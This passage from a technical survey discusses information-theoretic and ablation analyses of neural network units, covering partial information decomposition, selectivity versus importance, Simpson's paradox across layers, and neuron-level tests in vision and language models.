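| Layer | Redundancy (bits) | Unique information (bits) | Synergy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.69 |

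In the third layer, one unit holds the whole bit, so there is nothing to divide.

If the property is the entire picture (the brightness of both halves), each unit in layer 1 provides 1 bit about a different half. One would expect 2 bits of unique information, but the definition gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, because it compares how much information the units provide, not whether they provide the same information. Adding a requirement called the identity axiom rules out this result. However, *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that no general decomposition can satisfy both this axiom and Williams and Beer's axioms while keeping every part nonnegative. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) reviews the many measures proposed since then. Amounts of redundancy and synergy are therefore comparable only between studies that use the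 same definition.

The number of parts is a further obstacle. Five units require 7,579 parts and six require more than 7.8 million. *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* reduces them to a single number, the average number of units that one has to observe together to obtain a piece of information:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{\alpha} m_\alpha \Pi_\alpha}{I(X;A_1,\dots,A_n)}$$

Here $\Pi_\alpha$ is the size of part $\alpha$, in bits, and $m_\alpha$ is the smallest number of units that provides it. With Williams and Beer's redundancy, the complexity for the edge is 2 in the first layer, 1.69 in the second and 1 in the third.

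The study used another definition of redundancy, and its networks' activations could take only a few values, so the information in a layer is well defined. On handwritten digits and small photographs, the complexity of the information about category fell from one hidden layer to the next and during training. This fits Geiger's study of digit networks, which reported that single units carried more class information toward the output. In layers 5 and 6 of the cartoon-bird networks, the code seems instead to become more distributed, before single-unit information rises again in layer 7. The difference may come from the task, since those networks had to reproduce how several image properties influenced a player's responses.

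Losing a unit matters more when information is synergistic than when it is redundant. Losing one of 250 copies of a unit changes nothing, but losing one unit from the rotated layer reduces the layer's information from unlimited to 3.98 bits. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) found that removing the most synergistic units lowered performance more than removing the least synergistic ones. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes a trade-off in which synergy gives a group of units far greater capacity but reduces redundancy.

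*Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) uses redundancy as a learning goal for individual units in networks that store and recall patterns. *Skip-It?* (2025) uses it to identify whole layers that could be skipped in models that process images and text. These layers contain little beyond what the previous layer provides.

### What "discarded" can mean

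Researchers can mean several things when they write that a network discards a property, and each requires different evidence.

| Meaning of "discarded" | Evidence required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single units indicate the property less well | A falling layer profile, corrected for bias | Contrast in the deep layers of VGG-16 |
| A linear readout can no longer extract it | Low accuracy of a linear decoder that uses all units | Layout in the cartoon-bird networks, in part |
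| The layer no longer determines it | Images that differ in the property but produce the same activations | Brightness of the left half in the two-half picture |
| The output doesn't depend on it | No change in the output when a researcher changes only the property or its signal | Absence of a flanker effect on accuracy in the networks trained on the true direction, as partial evidence |

The third meaning is the hardest to establish in an ordinary network. *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* notes that two different inputs almost always produce different activations in a hidden layer, so the layer as a whole usually loses no information in Shannon's sense. A property can still become so faint that any realistic amount of noise would hide it, but the size of that loss depends on the assumed noise.

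For luminosity in VGG-16, the filters provide more direct evidence than the information profile. If the weights of each of the 64 first-layer filters summed exactly to zero, the layer would lose the overall brightness, except at the zero-padded borders. But one filter with a clearly nonzero sum would be enough to preserve it, and would contribute only 1/64 of its own score to the layer average. Muratore and colleagues found average weights near zero, which doesn't rule out such a filter. They trained their linear classifiers to predict category, not luminosity or contrast. Training decoders for those two properties on all the activations of each layer, in both the trained and the hybrid networks, would show whether training makes the information harder to read from the layer or only from single units.

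## Whether informative units matter to the network's output

A unit can carry information that later layers do not use. To test whether a network depends on a unit, researchers usually ablate it, which means fixing its activation at the same value for every image and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The unit then carries no information, and the loss of accuracy measures its importance.

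The fixed value is usually zero or the unit's average activation. Suppose a unit's activation is 4 for half the images and 6 for the other half, and a later unit adds it to its input with a weight of 1. Setting the activation to zero lowers the later unit's input by 5 on average, which may harm the network's performance even if the difference between 4 and 6 didn't matter. Setting it to the average, 5, removes only that difference. But if a unit's activation is 0 for 90% of images and 10 for the rest, its average is 1, a value it never takes. Setting the activation to the average then changes it for every image, while setting it to zero changes it for only 10% of them.

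This may be why Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that setting rectified units to their average did more damage than setting them to zero. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, instead use the constant that does the least damage, and report that this has advantages over other methods.

### Selective units and overall accuracy

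Morcos and colleagues asked whether units that respond mainly to one category matter more than others. They studied a fully connected network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and a 50-layer residual network for ImageNet. In the convolutional networks, they treated an entire feature map as one unit. They scored each unit with a selectivity index,

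$$\text{SI} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the average activation for the category that activates the unit most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is the average for all other categories. The index is 0 if the average is the same for every category and 1 if the unit responds to only one.

Selectivity and mutual information can rank units differently. With ten equally common categories, a unit that is on for only one has a selectivity index of 1 and carries 0.47 bits about the category, while a unit that is on for five has an index of 0.38 and carries 1 bit.

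Neither selectivity nor mutual information predicted a unit's importance well. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so the more selective feature maps tended to matter less. Mutual information gave similar results, except that it had some relationship with importance in the earliest and latest layers of the CIFAR-10 network. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might harm performance, and that explaining networks through such units may be misleading.

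### Damage to particular categories

Removing a single unit can severely reduce accuracy for a few categories while barely changing overall accuracy. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) studied an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of places. Removing one unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. With 365 equally common categories, a 23-point loss in one lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

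For over half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one category by more than 10 points. Part of this could be chance, since the measure picks the worst result out of 365 categories. Zhou and colleagues therefore rotated the layer's activations at random and removed one of the new directions instead of a unit. The worst-affected category then generally lost less accuracy, so the units were more specialised than arbitrary directions.

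Removing more selective units tended to cause smaller losses in overall accuracy but larger losses in the worst-affected category. Zhou and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict, from a unit's selectivity for each category, which category would lose the most accuracy. It was right for 38% of the units in networks it had not seen, whereas a random guess among 365 categories would be right 0.3% of the time.

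Removing several units did far more damage. When the researchers removed units one at a time, each time choosing the one whose loss most reduced accuracy on a given category, that accuracy fell by more than 40 points on average after ten removals. Removing random units made almost no difference. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise found that some units mattered for most categories, some only for particular ones, and some not at all.

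These results fit the earlier finding that a perfect detector of one category among many has very low average information. Overall accuracy and average information both give such a unit little weight, even though the network may rely heavily on it to recognize that category.

### Ranking units across a network and within a layer

In *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) found that the importance of informative units to the network's output also depends on whether one compares units within a layer or across the whole network. Their paper is a later version of the study by Geiger that advised against comparing layers.

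They used only fully connected networks. The networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, had two hidden layers of 100 units each. Those for CIFAR-10 had four hidden layers, with 250, 500, 250 and 500 units. The units used either rectifiers or the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. They also varied the methods that keep a network from fitting its training images too closely. For each setting, they averaged results over 50 networks with different random starting weights, or 35 for CIFAR-10.

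They reduced each activation to one bit, so a rectified unit counted as either on or off. Using more bins hardly changed the ranking of the units. They had 12,000 images for each of the first two datasets and 10,000 for CIFAR-10, which makes the first-order sampling bias less than 0.001 bits. But with one bit, a rectified unit that is on for every image scores zero, even if its activation varies widely and the network depends on it.

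Besides entropy and mutual information with the category, they computed each unit's highest specific information for any category. With ten equally common categories, a perfect detector of one of them scores 3.3 bits on this measure, compared with 0.47 bits of mutual information, so the measure favours specialised units. But if one category is especially easy to recognise, every unit in a layer may get its highest value from that category, and the ranking then doesn't reflect how well the units separate the others.

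Class information per unit rose from the first hidden layer to the second in the MNIST and FashionMNIST networks. It rose only slightly between the second and fourth layers in the CIFAR-10 networks, perhaps because many of their units were inactive or uninformative.

To test the units' importance, Amjad and colleagues removed units cumulatively in order of their scores and tracked the classification error. They preferred this to removing each unit on its own because their networks had many more units than necessary, so a single removal often had almost no effect.

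They first ranked the units from all layers together in the MNIST networks with rectifiers. Removing the least informative units first did more damage than removing units at random. The extra damage was small in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, but severe in those trained with dropout, a method that switches off random units during training. In the dropout networks, most first-layer units carried less class information than any second-layer unit. Removing the least informative units therefore eliminated almost the entire first layer before affecting the second, and the second layer lost the general features it needed to distinguish the digits.

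Within a single layer of the rectifier networks, the result was generally the opposite. Removing the least informative units did less damage than removing units at random, and removing the most informative did more. In the third hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, for example, about 70 of the 250 units were active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify images, but removing the rest had a negligible effect.

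In some layers, ranking units by class information predicted their importance to the network's output hardly better than chance. The researchers suspect that the second layer of the MNIST networks was so redundant that other units could replace even an informative one. They also suspect that units in the first layer of the CIFAR-10 networks were informative mainly in combination. The relationship between information and importance was also weak or unclear in networks with sigmoid units and in those trained with batch normalisation, which rescales activations.

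### How the relationship reverses

A trend that holds within every group can reverse when the groups are combined, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. The next table shows this for six imaginary units:

| Layer | Information about category (bits) | Accuracy lost when the unit is removed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 |
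| 2 | 0.55 | 2 |

Within each layer, more informative units are always more important, with a correlation of 1. Across all six units the correlation is −0.83, because second-layer units carry more information but matter less. If the losses from removing individual units add up, the total loss is 15 points for the three least informative units, compared with 3 for the three most informative.

Amjad and colleagues use the paradox to reconcile their findings with those of Morcos and colleagues. This could plausibly explain the MNIST results, which come from similar networks. But Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation separately for each layer of their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, so combining layers can't have produced those per-layer results. Most of the negative correlation with selectivity came from the early layers, and the later layers had no clear relationship. Their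 convolutional networks normally used batch normalisation, for which Amjad and colleagues found no clear relationship either, so the training method may explain part of the disagreement.

### Which comparisons between layers remain useful

Amjad and colleagues advise against comparing class information or selectivity across layers. Their argument is convincing for ranking units by importance. Someone who wants to shrink a network by removing uninformative units should choose them separately within each layer.

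*Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models* (2026) still ranks the neurons of all layers together in one of its comparison methods. The method ranks neurons by how strongly their activations correlate with the variety in a protein sequence, then sets the highest-ranked ones to zero. If correlations are generally stronger in some layers, the method mostly removes neurons from those layers, regardless of how much those neurons affect the output.

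Despite this argument, a layer profile can still describe where single units represent a property. Half a bit of information about an image's category is the same reduction in uncertainty in every layer, as long as the images and the estimation method are the same. The explanation based on Simpson's paradox also depends on a comparison between layers, namely the finding that class information rises with depth.

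The ablation results limit what one can conclude from a profile. Information about contrast peaks in the third convolutional layer of VGG-16 and then falls, but this doesn't show that the output depends most on contrast in that layer or that the deep layers no longer need it. Muratore and colleagues suggested that sensitivity to contrast becomes useless or harmful in the deep layers. One could test this by removing the deep units with the most contrast information and comparing the damage with that from removing random units in the same layer.

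Most ablation studies concern information about the category, which the network has to output. A unit's information about brightness or edge direction is less directly connected to accuracy. The most relevant evidence is a 2018 study by Ukita, described by Amjad and colleagues. Removing orientation-selective filters from the shallow layers of convolutional networks did more damage than removing unselective ones, while removing filters from deeper layers had little overall effect. This suggests that early layers use their information about orientation, though they may not use every property their units carry information about.

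### Changing selectivity during training

Ablation shows how a trained network performs without a unit, but not whether the network had to develop such units during training. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised the average selectivity index.

In a residual network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, penalizing selectivity reduced its average from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. When selectivity was reduced to 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the penalty, and it fell further when selectivity was below 0.10. In another network, trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by roughly 2 points. Rewarding selectivity significantly lowered accuracy in the Tiny ImageNet network, even at the weakest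 setting tested.

Penalizing selectivity in single units might only have moved it into weighted sums of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the weighted sum with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had not simply rotated the networks' activations.

But low selectivity doesn't imply low information. Suppose a unit's activation is always 1 for cats and either 0 or 2, equally often, for dogs. Both averages are 1, so the selectivity index is 0, yet the activation is enough to identify the category. In practice, Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation lowered the selectivity of feature maps but raised their class information. The experiments by Leavitt and Morcos therefore show that networks can do without highly selective units, but don't show that they can do without informative ones.

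In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked class selectivity in ResNet-50, a residual network whose layers form four successive modules, as it trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training images, then fell in the first three modules but stayed high in the last. Penalising selectivity in the first three modules from the start of training lowered accuracy throughout, whereas penalising it only after the first pass made little difference. Selective units may therefore help a network learn even if they matter little once it is trained.

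In the fully trained network, removing the most selective units first did less damage than random removal in the first three modules and more damage in the last. The researchers ranked all the units of a module together, so differences between its layers could have affected the result, as in Simpson's paradox. In the third module, for example, deeper layers were more selective. But the layers of the second module were about equally selective, and random removal still did more damage there. So differences between layers probably don't fully explain the result, and selectivity can be a poor guide to importance even among units at similar depths.

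### Class information and connectivity in a spiking network

*Rare Events, Real Signals* examined whether informative neurons have more connections in a residual network whose units emit spikes. The network correctly classified 72% of the images in CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 categories. It processed each image in four time steps, so a neuron could fire up to four times per image. The researchers counted two neurons in successive layers as connected if their spikes coincided much more often than they did after a random shift in time.

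Class information per neuron increased with depth. In the last layer, neurons with more connections carried more of it, and a group of neurons had both very many connections and high information. When the images were altered slightly to make the network misclassify them, the relationship between a neuron's firing and the joint activity of its connected inputs changed little in neurons with high information and much more in those with low information.

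These connections are correlations, not necessarily direct links. Two neurons that both respond to pictures of bicycles will fire together even if neither affects the other, so a shared preference for some categories could produce both the connections and the information. Firing rates could also contribute to both. A neuron that hardly ever fires can carry very little information, and the few times it fires together with other neurons are less likely to be statistically significant. The researchers did not remove any neurons, and they describe tests of cause and effect as a next step.

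### Tests in language models

Changing a single unit can have a large effect on a language model's output. *TopK Language Models* (2025) selected neurons that responded to a narrow range of meanings and added a constant to one neuron's activation at every position in the text. Increasing the activation of a neuron associated with work made the model write more about work. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) multiplied one neuron's activation by factors from 0 to 2. In most examples, this could change the model's top answer from a state's capital to the state itself.

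Neither study selected its neurons by mutual information. Raising an activation above its usual level shows only that the unit can influence the output, not that the model normally relies on it. Multiplying the activation by 0, which is the same as ablation, tests reliance more directly.

In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) directly compared a ranking by information with one by ablation. They gave five language models a short record containing a website's name and its numerical internet address, and asked for one of the two. They looked for the responsible neurons inside attention heads, using "neuron" to mean one of the numbers that a head outputs. They had already used ablation to narrow the search to between one and nine heads per model.

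The information ranking ordered neurons by the mutual information between each neuron's activation, sorted into eight equally filled bins, and the type of prompt, which was either a question about the record or an arithmetic question without a record. The ablation ranking ordered them by how much the probability of the correct answer fell when the neuron was set to zero. The same neuron ranked first by both methods in only one of the five models. In three others, the top neurons were different but in the same head, and in the last they were in different heads.

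Comparing only the top neurons is a strict test, because small errors can change which one comes first. The two kinds of prompt are also so different that several neurons may separate them almost perfectly and have nearly equal scores. A correlation between the full rankings would show more clearly how far the methods disagree. Another problem is that a standard attention head passes these numbers on only through weighted sums, so a single number need not be meaningful, just as in a transformer's running sum.

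Still, the results include a clear case in which importance and information differ. In Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, the neuron with the largest ablation effect was hardly better than a random neuron from the same head at detecting prompts that asked for information from the record. It ranked a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one only 66.5% of the time, where chance is 50%, and random neurons averaged 63%. The whole head ranked the pair correctly essentially every time.

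The connection between an activation and a label can also change with the data. Kadir and colleagues applied the same detectors, without retraining, to internet records from another source and to general-knowledge questions. The detectors based on whole heads still worked well, but the single-neuron detectors scored below chance in three of the five models. Two of those three neurons had separated the original examples almost perfectly.
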